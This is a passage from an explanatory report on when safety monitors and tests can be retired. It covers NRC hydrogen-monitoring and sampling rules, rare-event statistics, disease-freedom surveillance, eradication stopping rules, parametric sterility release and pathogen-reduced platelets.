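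The oxygen monitors were also removed from the technical specifications, but the limit on oxygen, 4 per cent by volume, remained. The staff first considered keeping the limit under the fourth criterion, then returned to the second because the plants' accident analyses assume that the containment is inert when the accident begins. They considered a separate licence requirement for the monitors redundant as long as the limit remained. Operators also had to confirm that they had suitable hydrogen monitoring, and oxygen monitoring where relevant, and commit to maintaining it.

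The NRC argued from experience that equipment could remain reliable without being covered by the technical specifications. Its rule on station blackouts, in which a plant loses its normal and emergency alternating-current power, did not require technical specifications for the alternative power source, and the NRC said that reliability had improved after the rule. But the figures it quoted were for emergency diesel generators, which are different equipment, so they only indirectly support a decision about gas monitors.

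### What the changes saved

The NRC's staff estimated the savings in 2002 dollars, assuming an average reactor would run for another 35 years. They estimated that operating and maintaining the monitors cost about $100,000 per reactor a year and expected the lower grade to halve that. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the saving was worth $650,000 over the reactor's remaining life. After the staff deducted $132,500 for new equipment, paperwork and the NRC's own review, the net saving was about $517,000 per reactor, or $53 million for all 103.

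Recombiners cost about $36,000 a year to run. Dropping them would save about $438,000 at each of the 30 reactors with Mark I or II containments (about $13 million in all) and about $450,000 at each of the other 73 (about $33 million). This brings the total savings from the whole change to about $99 million.

The staff entered zero for the safety cost of cheaper monitors because they could not quantify it. They acknowledged that the new instruments might be less reliable and that a misleading reading could lead to a mistaken evacuation or a failure to evacuate, but they expected the effect to be negligible. The $53 million is therefore an estimate of the money saved, based partly on industry figures, and provides little evidence about whether the downgrade was safe.

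For the recombiners they could do better. The machines might still have been useful in Mark I and II containments several days into an accident, when oxygen from the split water had built up. The staff used the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to calculate the most that this could be worth. In simplified form, the calculation is

value = C × Z × f × (D₁ − D₀)

where f is the yearly frequency of accidents that damage the core but leave the containment intact until late. D₁ is the radiation dose to the public if the containment then ruptures, and D₀ the dose if it holds. Both are in person-rem, which add up the doses of everyone exposed. Z is $2,000 per person-rem, and C is 13.05, which converts a yearly amount into its present value over 35 years.

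For accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant, f was 2.57 × 10⁻⁶, D₁ was 182,000 and D₀ was 52, which gives about $12,200. Fires added $9,100, bringing the total to about $21,300 per reactor. This estimate was deliberately pessimistic, since it assumed that the containment would always rupture without recombiners and never with them, and it used the dose from a rupture within about 11 hours, although a rupture after several days would probably release less. Even so, the total was less than a twentieth of what a plant would save by not running the recombiners.

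Maintaining recombiners located inside the containment exposed workers to radiation. The staff estimated this exposure at 0.88 person-rem a year for a boiling-water reactor, the kind that has a Mark I or II containment. The recombiners could spare the public an average of at most 0.82 person-rem a year. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that maintenance could cause about as much exposure as the recombiners prevented. The staff also accepted Christie's argument that starting and watching the recombiners might distract operators from more urgent work early in an accident.

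### Fukushima and the petition for better monitors

In March 2011, hydrogen explosions badly damaged reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Later that month, Wald (2011) reported in *U.S. Dropped Nuclear Rule Meant to Avert Hydrogen Explosions* that the United States had decided to let reactors phase out recombiners. Paul Blanch, an industry critic who said he had helped install such equipment at a reactor in Connecticut, told The New York Times that the NRC had "gutted the rule" to save companies money. The NRC answered that the containments were strong enough or that other methods would do. The industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes dismissed the story in a post titled *No There There in NYT Story* (2011).

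Blanch was right that cost was a motive, and the NRC had published the figures. But the old recombiners would probably have made little difference in an accident on that scale, because they could not handle so much hydrogen. Fukushima exposed a problem with filling containments with nitrogen, which the NRC had continued to require for the same types of containment in the United States. The plant's containments were full of nitrogen, and experts had widely regarded this as a solution to the hydrogen problem.

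The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) explains why filling the containment with nitrogen was not enough. A severe accident can produce almost three times as much hydrogen, by volume, as the nitrogen originally in the containment. If the containment fails, the hydrogen escapes into the surrounding reactor building, where it mixes with air and can explode. A researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had warned in 1990 that burning hydrogen would probably threaten such buildings. A list of the hazards should therefore have included hydrogen outside the containment as well as inside it.

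The Council concluded that operators need to be able to vent hydrogen safely and in good time. This supports the decision to keep hydrogen monitors, since the staff had listed guiding venting as one of their uses. If the NRC had granted Christie's petition in full, it would have stopped requiring the monitors eight years before Fukushima.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a citizens' group that criticized the 2003 rule, had also asked for igniters that would work during a station blackout, which the existing ones would not. The NRC left this to a separate study, which ended in 2007 with the addition of backup power. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and its guidance covered the igniters' power supply. It also ordered stronger vents for Mark I and II containments.

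In October 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to strengthen several parts of the hydrogen rule. Among other things, it asked for hydrogen and oxygen monitors that had passed the formal tests for equipment in harsh conditions. It also objected that hydrogen monitors did not have to be working until 90 minutes after emergency cooling water began to flow into the reactor. NRDC's *U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulators Ignore Severe Accident Hydrogen Explosion Risks* (2014) repeated the wider charge that American reactors lacked adequate protection.

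The NRC took nine years to answer and then refused, in *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020). After Three Mile Island, it had required readings within 30 minutes. From 1998 it let operators instead have readings in time for the decisions that depended on them, after allowing for more urgent work in the control room, which in practice meant within 90 minutes. The NRC held that the formal tests were unnecessary for accidents beyond the design basis, and that better instruments would not substantially improve safety. Under the severe accident guidelines, operators were to use other instruments if a key one failed.

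The two sides were partly answering different questions. The NRDC wanted proof that the monitors would work early in a severe accident, while the NRC had concluded that a failure would add little to the overall risk. Deriving the time limit from the decisions seems sensible, and is the reason to list the monitor's uses. Relying on other instruments is harder to assess, because they would be exposed to the same accident. An operator who depends on them should check that they would survive whatever disables the hydrogen monitor.

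### Sampling after an accident

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required reactors to have a post-accident sampling system, which let staff draw and analyse highly radioactive water and air from a damaged plant. According to the NRC's *Revised Criteria for Post Accident Sampling Systems* (1999), staff had to get most results within three hours of deciding to take a sample, and chloride results within 24 hours.

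An assessment in the mid-1980s found that the system had only marginal benefits but cost very little to maintain, and the requirement stayed. By the late 1990s, two groups of reactor owners argued that the cost was high and the benefit nil. They said the results would arrive later than other indications of the same conditions, and could be wrong because radioactive material settled in the sampling pipes. The NRC largely agreed, but before deciding it asked emergency services outside the plants whether they would miss the information.

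The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Combustion Engineering Owners Group (CEOG) Application to Eliminate the Post-Accident Sampling System* (1999) lists the decisions that the measurements were introduced to inform. The next table compares these decisions with the outcome in the NRC's *Notice of Availability for Referencing in License Amendment Applications* (2000), which dropped the requirement for all 15 measurements on the NRC's list. The "sump" is the low point of the containment, where spilled water collects.

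| Measurement | Decision it was meant to inform | What the NRC accepted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive substances in the coolant, sump and containment air | How badly the core is damaged and how to protect the public | Radiation monitors and plant readings at first, then samples under a contingency plan |
| Hydrogen in the containment air | Whether the gas could burn, and how badly the core is damaged | Installed hydrogen monitors, with samples later if needed |
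| Boron in the sump | Whether the water could cool the core without restarting a chain reaction | Calculation, with samples available to confirm it |
| pH of the sump | Whether radioactive iodine could return to the air | Calculation, with samples available to confirm it |
| Dissolved gases and boron in the coolant | Whether gas pockets could form, and whether the reactor could reach cold shutdown | No dedicated replacement |
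| Oxygen, chlorides and pH in the coolant, and chlorides in the sump | Whether metal parts might crack from corrosion | No dedicated replacement |

Where there was no dedicated replacement, the staff's general finding applied, that the information was either unnecessary or effectively available from other readings.

The three commitments the notice asked operators to make included contingency plans for taking highly radioactive samples, which would help with long-term recovery and public concerns. Operators also had to be able to measure radioactive iodine outside the plant, so that officials could limit how much of it people consumed in food and drink.

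The remaining commitment concerned accidents that other instruments might miss. Thermometers above the core show when fuel overheats, but a mechanical impact or a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction can damage fuel without any sign of overheating. Sampling could have revealed that damage. The NRC let operators use their normal sampling system instead, or work out the damage from radiation levels in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor.

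The Advisory Committee supported removing the system but was less willing to give up some of the measurements. It thought operators relied on other sources mainly because the sampling systems were badly designed. It doubted that anyone could predict the sump's chemistry accurately enough after an accident, and said that operators would have to measure the pH. The committee suggested continuous instruments for pH and for radioactive substances in the containment, and asked the staff to consider requiring them. The 2000 notice relied on contingency plans instead. After an operator commented, the staff added that emergency drills need not include these plans. An unpractised plan for handling highly radioactive samples seems a poor substitute if the measurement matters as much as the committee thought.

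Removing the system also affected other parts of the licence. Its pipes ran through the containment wall and could leak, so it was part of a leak-testing programme. The operator could drop it from the programme only after cutting and capping the pipes or otherwise closing the leakage path.

The sampling system also served as a backup for the hydrogen monitors. The technical specifications allowed both channels of the hydrogen monitor to be out of service for up to 72 hours, and their explanatory text gave the sampling system as part of the reason. In 2000, the NRC justified removing the sampling system partly by pointing to the high-grade hydrogen monitors, but in 2003 it downgraded those monitors. NRC staff noticed the connection, and the 2003 notice states that Category 3 monitors would also be adequate in the early phases of an accident. Anyone who now proposed to remove the hydrogen monitors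 would have to reopen the decision on sampling, because the main alternative for measuring hydrogen directly is a contingency plan that plant staff may never have rehearsed.

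## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Suppose a company has concluded that a hazard is gone, has replaced the monitor's other functions, and has had no alarms since the design change. The manager who signs the decision will want to know how strongly the absence of alarms supports it. Statistical methods can measure this fairly exactly, but for rare disasters the absence of alarms is weak evidence.

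### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the hazard shows itself in any one trial, where a trial might be a year of operation or a single surgical procedure. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set that chance at 5 per cent and take logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

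When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. Thirty clean years therefore put the yearly rate below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 300 clean years are needed to put it below 1 per cent.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley, a Canadian statistician, set it out in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* A later paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3 per cent, which is little reassurance if the complication is fatal.

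A clean record is still unusually informative for its length. Cook (2023), in *First time seeing a rare event*, points out that the range of plausible rates shrinks in proportion to 1/n when nothing has happened in n trials, but only to 1/√n when the record is a moderate mixture of successes and failures. After a single event, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.1/n to 4.7/n, which puts the upper limit roughly half as high again as for a clean record.

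O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* gives three conditions for the rule: independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Industrial records often fail to meet the conditions of independence and constant probability. Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same software, so an hour of flight with both working was one trial of that software, not two. Years of flights on Ariane 4 were little evidence of how the software would behave on a faster rocket.

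Managers can also mislead themselves by reviewing only the monitors that have been quiet. If a company has 100 monitors, each for an event that happens in one year out of ten, about 35 of them will have detected nothing after a decade. A manager who picks those 35 for retirement and applies the rule of three to each will conclude that the yearly rate is probably below 30 per cent. That is true but too weak to be useful, and the manager may be tempted to draw a much stronger conclusion.

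Adding up several of these limits causes the opposite problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining probabilities compounds the rule's pessimism. Ten hazards with clean records are unlikely all to be at their upper limits at once, so the sum of the ten limits overstates the total risk.

### Surveys that can miss the hazard

The rule of three also assumes that the monitor detects every event. If it detects only a fraction s of them, the limit rises to 3/(ns), so a detector that catches half of all leaks needs a record twice as long to reach the same limit.

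For a hazard that may simply still be there, such as a forgotten cylinder, it is more useful to ask how likely it is to have survived several searches. Let π be the probability, before any searching, that the hazard persists, and q the probability that one survey finds it if it does. A persisting hazard escapes n independent surveys with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the hazard is gone, every survey comes back clean, assuming that someone follows up any false alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the hazard persists after n clean surveys:

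π(1 − q)ⁿ / [π(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − π]

If π = 0.1, q = 0.5 and n = 5, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.003125, and dividing by 0.903125 gives about 0.35 per cent. Five rather poor surveys have therefore reduced the doubt from 10 per cent to about a thirtieth of that.

That result is sensitive to both inputs. If π is 0.5, the same five surveys leave a probability of 3 per cent. If π is 0.1 but each survey has only a 10 per cent chance of success, they leave about 6 per cent, which is still more than half of the starting 10 per cent.

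Independence between surveys matters even more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the surveys cannot detect this hazard, perhaps because the cylinder is behind a wall where nobody looks. Five clean surveys then leave a 1.4 per cent chance that the hazard remains, and a thousand would still leave 1.1 per cent. After the first few, the reviewer would learn more from a different kind of search than from another survey.

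A clean record cannot be used to estimate q. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that where an animal infection is absent, the data contain only true negatives and perhaps false positives, so they cannot show how often a test would miss a real case. q has to be estimated somewhere the hazard exists, or through a deliberate trial. At a chemical plant, the trial could involve releasing a known, harmless amount of gas near the detector to see whether it responds.

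### Proving a country free of a parasite

Veterinary authorities have had to make this reasoning routine, because disease-free countries want to use that status in trade or restrict imports to protect it. Absolute proof that a country is free of a disease would require a perfect test on every animal, so the usual substitute is a scenario tree. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced this method for combining different kinds of surveillance.

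Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied it to the fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway. The parasite lives in foxes and rodents but can infect people, and more than 90 per cent of untreated patients die within ten years. None of the three countries had ever found it. They required owners to deworm dogs and cats before bringing them in. To justify these rules, which were stricter than the European Union's, the countries needed to show that they were free of the parasite.

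The calculation starts with a design prevalence, P*, which is the lowest level of infection that the survey sets out to detect. For foxes the researchers chose 1 per cent. If a test has sensitivity Se, the chance that N foxes produce at least one positive is

1 − (1 − Se × P*)ᴺ

With 300 foxes and a sensitivity of 0.8, that is about 91 per cent. The researchers did the same calculation for raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents, then multiplied together the chances that each species' survey would miss the parasite. They used the result to update a starting probability of 0.5 that the country was infected. Before each new year, they raised the probability of infection to allow for the arrival of an infected animal. For Sweden, the averages of their assumptions imply about a 14 per cent chance each year that imported dogs would start an infection. Older evidence therefore counts for less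 over time, and the final answer depended so heavily on recent surveys that lowering the starting probability to 0.2 did not change it.

The size of a survey was a poor guide to its value. Swedish inspectors examined about 88,000 pigs in ten years, but the survey had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the parasite in any given year, because few pigs would be infected and inspectors would usually miss the signs. For rodents, the researchers assumed that the laymen who dissected them in Sweden were a tenth as likely to spot an infection as the biologists who did so in Finland. Applying the Finnish detection rate to the Swedish rodents raised the yearly chance of detection from 0.20 to 0.88.

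The model gave a probability of 0.99 that Sweden was free of the parasite in December 2009. The paper appeared on 11 February 2011. Sweden detected the parasite for the first time that month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. Tests on another 2,985 foxes found it established in three regions, at a prevalence of about 0.1 per cent.

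The parasite was probably already in Sweden by 2009, because it had become established in three regions. The surveys probably missed it because "free" meant only that prevalence was below the design prevalence, and the real prevalence was a tenth of that. Wahlström and colleagues had raised this possibility. When they lowered the assumed level in foxes to 0.05 per cent, the probability that Sweden was free fell to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 they had started with. Sweden had tested 2,962 foxes in ten years without a positive. By the rule of three, that puts the upper limit on prevalence at about 0.1 per cent, even with a perfect test, so a lower prevalence could not be ruled out.

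The parasite was also unevenly spread. *Parasites in the changing world* reports that at most 1 per cent of Swedish foxes carry it overall, but more than half of fox droppings in some small areas contained its eggs. Three hundred foxes from the wrong districts are therefore much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes how researchers later chose their sampling sites by looking for places where rodents lived. They found the parasite in all four regions they studied, including two where nobody had known whether it was present.

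The method is still useful. It gave Finland and Norway 0.98 each, and neither reported infected animals in 2024, according to *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*. But the result depends largely on the design prevalence, so the choice of that figure needs a reason. One basis for choosing it is the level at which the consequences begin. A country keeps its official brucellosis-free status only if at least 99.8 per cent of its cattle herds are free of the disease, so *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* tested the surveillance system against infection levels of 0.1 per cent and below, to leave a margin. Researchers face the same choice when they survey former nuclear sites before release, and in trials of medical AI, where they have to set an acceptable margin in advance.

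For a designed-out hazard, the equivalent of the design prevalence is the smallest remnant that could do serious harm. At the bottling works this is one full cylinder, so a survey that would reliably find ten is little evidence that none remain. Sampling works poorly when the remnant is both rare and dangerous. Testing a few vials from a batch of medicine for sterility has the same weakness.

It may be more honest to claim that the risk from a hazard is negligible than that the hazard is gone. Scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, takes a long time to develop, and vets cannot test for it in living animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that in 2013 the European Union replaced its category of countries "free" of classical scrapie with one for countries at "negligible risk".

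### Whether the monitor is worth its cost

"Negligible" still needs a number, and it depends on what is at stake. A simple rule is to keep the monitor while

p × d × L > C

where p is the yearly chance that the hazard is present or returns, d the chance that the monitor detects it in time, L the loss that detection would avoid, and C the yearly cost of the monitor. C should include any harm the monitoring does, such as false alarms and accidents during testing. L covers only the part of the loss that a warning can prevent, so an alarm that sounds when it is too late to leave the building has an L close to zero, however bad the fire.

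Suppose the monitor costs $200,000 a year, d is 0.8 and L is $500 million. The break-even value of p is

200,000 / (0.8 × 500,000,000) = 0.0005

or once in 2,000 years. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that p is below 0.0005 takes 3/0.0005 = 6,000 system-years without an event. A hundred identical plants would need 60 years, and by then they would probably no longer be identical. A single event along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 9,400 system-years.

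No operator can wait that long, so most of the evidence has to come from the design. Surveys can reduce the probability that the hazard is still there. With q = 0.5, eleven clean, independent surveys lower even a 50 per cent probability to less than 0.05 per cent. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the hazard will come back next year. Judging that requires an argument about what would have to go wrong first.

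Such an argument splits a rare event into more common ones that people can measure without waiting thousands of years. Suppose the hazard can return only if a supplier sends the wrong chemical, which happens once in 50 years, and the storeman then accepts it, which happens once in 100 such deliveries. The yearly chance is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, safely below break-even. The supplier's records for all its customers could support the first number. About 300 trial deliveries of the wrong chemical would support the second if the storeman caught them all.

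The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the supplier puts the right label on the wrong drum, the same mistake causes the bad delivery and prevents the storeman's check from catching it. The yearly chance is then close to the rate of mislabelling, and someone has to test the contents. Much of the work in a design argument is looking for single mistakes that can cause both failures.

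The reviewer should also allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that p is 0.0001 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has missed something and it is 0.01. The average is 0.00109, about twice the break-even value, so the monitor should stay even though her best guess alone would justify retiring it. To retire it, she needs to reduce the 10 per cent, for example by having someone outside the project look for flaws in the argument, because refining the 0.0001 would barely change the average.

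### When to stop a search

The break-even rule treats each year separately, but p falls as clean surveys accumulate, so a monitor worth its cost this year may not be worth it in three years. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) allowed for this decline when working out when to stop looking for an invasive plant. Managers had been declaring plants eradicated by ad hoc judgement, by how long the seeds were thought to survive in the soil, or once the chance that the plant was still present fell below an arbitrary 1 or 5 per cent. Regan and colleagues instead chose the number of clean surveys that minimised the total expected cost, including both the surveys and the damage if the plant escaped after surveying stopped. They solved the problem exactly with stochastic dynamic programming, a technique for choosing the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and found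 that a simple rule of thumb gave nearly the same answer.

Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014), in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, applied the approach to foxes on Phillip Island in Australia, where foxes had helped reduce ten colonies of little penguins to one. They estimated that 11 foxes were left in June 2012 and asked how long the rangers should continue after they stopped finding any. The expected cost of declaring success after d years without a fox is

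(d − 1)Cₘ + (1 − P)Cₚ

Here d is a number of years, Cₘ is the yearly cost of the programme (AU$160,000), P is the probability that the foxes are gone, and Cₚ is the cost of stopping too early. Cₚ was set at AU$960,000, the cost of repeating six years' work.

The cheapest choice was to stop after three years, when P was only 0.69 and the expected cost was about AU$620,000. A fourth year would have paid for itself only if it had raised P to about 0.86. Waiting until P passed 0.9 would have taken seven years in total, and the four extra years of management would have cost AU$640,000, two-thirds of the cost of starting again.

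Stopping with a 31 per cent chance of failure makes sense only because failure is assumed to cost little. Cₚ covers the rangers' time but not dead penguins or harm to the island's tourist trade, which brings in almost 500,000 visitors a year. With Cₚ at 100 times the yearly cost, the best time to stop could be as late as nine years. The higher Cₚ is the better guide for a hazard that can kill people, and the main lesson from the foxes is how much the best stopping time depends on Cₚ.

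The probabilities are also uncertain. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* points out that Regan's method needs estimates of how detectable and persistent a species is, which are often hard to get, and uses the pattern of past sightings instead.

Regan and colleagues tested their rule on bitterweed, a daisy that poisons livestock, and judged that the Australian programme had, if anything, been too cautious about when to stop. *Killing off alien invaders* (2014) reports that the programme ended four years after the weed seemed to have gone, and that many years later someone found a small infestation at the original site. Stopping may still have been the right decision, since any rule that weighs costs will accept some failures, but the reappearance shows the value of keeping a cheap way to notice them. Brisbane City Council's *Bitter weed* tells anyone who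 sees the plant to report it within 24 hours, which costs far less than sending out survey teams.

### Records that depend on the monitor

All these calculations assume that monitoring doesn't affect the hazard, and critics of retiring monitors can fairly object that it often does. A driver may slow down because of the camera, and a fitter may tighten a joint properly because he knows the detector will sound if he doesn't. The clean record is then evidence about the system with the monitor in place, but the manager needs to know how safe the system would be without it.

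The foxes are a clear case because the rangers searched for them largely by trapping, poisoning and shooting them. Rout and colleagues assumed that without this the population would grow by about a third each year. The searching may also have made the remaining foxes harder for later surveys to find, since the survivors are the wary ones that avoid traps and baits. A year without finding a fox would then be weaker evidence that they were gone than it was in the model.

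Sweden's import rules raise the same difficulty. Wahlström and colleagues thought the countries' apparent freedom from the tapeworm was probably due largely to geographical isolation and the rules. Ten years without finding the tapeworm would therefore have been a poor reason to stop deworming dogs, because the deworming had probably helped keep it out.

The break-even rule can take account of this. Let p₁ be the yearly chance of the hazard with the monitor in place and p₀ the chance without it. If detection avoids the whole loss, the monitor's yearly benefit is

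[p₀ − p₁(1 − d)] × L

When p₀ equals p₁, this reduces to the earlier p × d × L. Suppose p₁ is 0.0002, with d and L as before. If behaviour would not change without the monitor, the monitor is worth $80,000 a year, which is less than its $200,000 cost. If people would become careless without it and p₀ would rise to 0.001, it is worth $480,000 a year and should stay. The record could be identical in both cases, because it contains information only about p₁.

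How seriously to take the objection depends on what causes the hazard. A gas detector does not reduce leaks. Inspecting steel does not slow rusting either, although it may if the inspector has any rust spots repainted. The maintenance log should show such repairs, and a monitor that regularly prompts them does not count as having a clean record. But people often change their behavior when they are monitored, and so do animals that learn to avoid traps.

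The objection is much weaker if the design change has made the harmful act impossible, because carelessness then cannot bring the hazard back. Workers at the bottling works cannot leak a gas that is not there, but they can still accept the wrong drum. The objection therefore applies to the storeman's label check, which should stay.

If a company is unsure whether being watched affects how staff work, it can remove the visible monitor at a few sites and compare them with the rest, using another measurement that staff do not see from day to day. The disaster will be too rare to compare, so the trial would have to count more common mistakes that could lead to it, such as unread labels or loose joints. The company should decide beforehand how large an increase in these mistakes would make it put the monitor back.

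## Replacing tests for harm with checks on the design

A company that retires a test for harm often replaces it with a design check, like the storeman's label checks at the bottling works or the oxygen monitors in nitrogen-filled containments. The check can be much better than the old test, but it misses hazards that bypass the feature being checked.

Let f be the chance that the protective feature fails in a given batch, and b the chance that the hazard gets round it, for example by entering at a later step. The design check catches a share c of the failures and none of the bypasses. A test for harm catches a share s of both. If f and b are small, the chance that a harmful batch gets through is roughly

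- f(1 − c) + b with the design check alone
- (f + b)(1 − s) with the harm test alone

The design check is therefore the better of the two when

c × f/(f + b) > s

The fraction f/(f + b) is the share of all trouble that comes from the feature failing. If that share is 95 per cent and the check catches 98 per cent of failures, a harm test would have to catch more than 93 per cent of bad batches to do better. If half the trouble comes from elsewhere, a harm test that catches 50 per cent of bad batches is slightly better than the same check. Improving the check can't reduce the risk below b, the part that comes from other causes.

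### Releasing sterile medicines without a sterility test

Manufacturers of injections traditionally take some finished vials from each batch, put the contents in a nutrient medium and see whether anything grows. Under parametric release, they sell the batch based on the steriliser's records instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved this in 1985, for certain large-volume injections.

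The weakness of the old test is mostly arithmetic. As in the fox surveys, if a proportion p of the vials are contaminated, a sample of 20 includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁰:

| Contaminated vials | Chance that a 20-vial test includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test about 300 vials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting contamination that affects one vial in 100. If it affected one in a million, the manufacturer would have to test about three million, which could be more than the whole batch.

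These figures assume that every microbe grows in the laboratory, but some do not. If the medium supports only half of the contaminants, the chance of detecting a 1 per cent contamination rate drops from 18 to under 10 per cent. FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) cites both small samples and selective media in concluding that the test typically detects only major errors that contaminate many units.

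False alarms are a further problem. If analysts accidentally contaminated one vial in 1,000 while handling it, about 2 per cent of sterile batches would fail. That is roughly a thousand times the chance of detecting real contamination that affects one vial in a million. A failed test on a well-made batch would therefore nearly always result from handling in the laboratory.

The steriliser's records are more informative because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. If a vial starts with N₀ organisms and D is the number of minutes needed to kill nine-tenths of them at a given temperature, the number expected to survive after t minutes is

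N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If each vial starts with 100 organisms and D is one minute, eight minutes of sterilization leaves 100 × 10⁻⁸ organisms per vial, or one survivor per million vials. FDA accepts such calculations, which can put the chance of an organism surviving in any unit below one in a million.

The answer depends heavily on D. If the organisms are hardier spores with a D of two minutes, the same eight minutes leave 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01 organisms per vial, so about one vial in 100 is not sterile. The thermometer would still show a perfect cycle, and a 20-vial sterility test would miss the problem four times out of five. A manufacturer therefore has to know which microbes go into the steriliser, and how many, as well as how the steriliser performs. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), the EU's guideline on parametric release, calls for a count of the microbes in every batch before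 sterilisation. The manufacturer must also identify any organisms it finds to confirm they do not form spores.

Both regulators ask for more than a temperature chart. FDA expects each load to include a physical, chemical or biological indicator, placed where it shows that the load went through the process. The Commission wants two independent systems to check each sterilisation record, such as two people or a person and a validated computer. It also requires calibrated instruments, periodic requalification of the equipment and an assessment of any change that might affect sterility.

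If the process data fail, a manufacturer cannot fall back on the old sterility test to release the batch. FDA expects the manufacturer to reject the load unless there is an approved way to reprocess it. Passing the sterility test is not enough because a pass on 20 vials is compatible with up to 14 per cent of the batch being contaminated. If a pass were enough, a manager with an expensive load and a doubtful temperature record would have an incentive to order the weaker test.

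The sterility standard still applies, and FDA requires any unit tested later, for instance in an investigation after sale, to meet it. *Guidance on Parametric Release*, from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, says that the people who assess the product and those who inspect the factory should jointly decide whether to permit parametric release, and can jointly withdraw that permission.

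An earlier version of the European guideline, reproduced in *GMP Rules Annex 17*, counted a period of satisfactory sterility tests as part of the case for dropping the test. Those results were weak evidence for the same reason that the test was worth dropping. The 2018 version instead calls for a history of good manufacturing practice, a robust sterility programme and an evaluation of any existing historical data.

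Parametric release is allowed only for products sterilised in their final, sealed container. The heat reaches any microbes already in the vial, and others can get in afterwards only through a leak. In the notation above, b is close to zero as long as the seal holds, so the Commission also requires manufacturers to validate the container's integrity. If a company sterilises a liquid first and fills the vials later, even perfect sterilisation records don't show whether microbes got in during filling.

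### Blood platelets treated to kill bacteria

Platelets are blood cells that help form clots, and hospitals give them to patients at risk of bleeding. Blood banks usually store them at room temperature for five to seven days, long enough for a few bacteria to multiply to a dangerous number. According to FDA's *Bacterial Risk Control Strategies for Blood Collection Establishments and Transfusion Services* (2019), about one unit in 2,500 is contaminated on the day of transfusion, even after the commonly used single culture test. Most of these units cause no recognised illness. Reported rates of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, range from one in 100,000 units when hospitals report cases to one in 10,000 when researchers actively look for them.

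Culture tests are weak partly because of timing. A sample taken a day after collection may contain no bacteria even when the bag does, and the few in the bag then have days to multiply. In the surveillance data that FDA cites, at least 95 per cent of septic reactions came from platelets four or five days old. Blood banks can take larger samples later or test again, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) points out that no screening method is likely to detect every pathogen.

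In 2014 FDA approved a different approach, pathogen reduction. Staff add a chemical, a synthetic psoralen, to the platelets and shine ultraviolet light on the bag. This damages the genetic material of microbes so that they cannot multiply. Platelets have no nucleus and do not need to multiply. Under FDA's guidance, platelets treated according to the instructions need no further measures against bacteria.

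Blood banks may not drop everything else, however. FDA's *Manufacture of Blood Components Using a Pathogen Reduction Device in Blood Establishments* (2021) and the agency's guidance on particular infections treat the safeguards one by one:

| Safeguard | Position for treated platelets |
|---|---|
| Bacterial culture and rapid tests | May be dropped |
| Gamma irradiation, which disables donor white cells that could attack the patient | May be dropped |
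| Test for *Babesia*, a parasite spread by ticks | May be dropped |
| Malaria test for donors with a relevant history or travel | Draft guidance would allow treatment instead |
| Other required infection tests on each donation | Kept unless FDA has accepted an alternative |
| Questions about the donor's medical history | Kept, although *Babesia* questions may go |
| Platelet yield and acidity | Kept, with treated platelets sampled separately |

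FDA's *Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Transfusion-Transmitted Babesiosis* (2019) requires a *Babesia* test in 14 states and Washington, D.C., unless the blood bank treats the component with an approved device. In practice, this exception did not cover red blood cells, where the parasite lives, because no approved device could treat them when FDA wrote the guidance. A bank that separates one donation into platelets and red cells would therefore still need the test. Testing also lets blood banks tell donors without symptoms that they are infected, which treating the blood cannot do.

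FDA's proposal for selective malaria testing of donors would cover treated platelets and plasma, according to AABB's *FDA Draft Guidance Proposes Selective Donor Testing Strategy for Malaria Risk* (2025). FDA's *Blood Guidances* still lists it as a draft.

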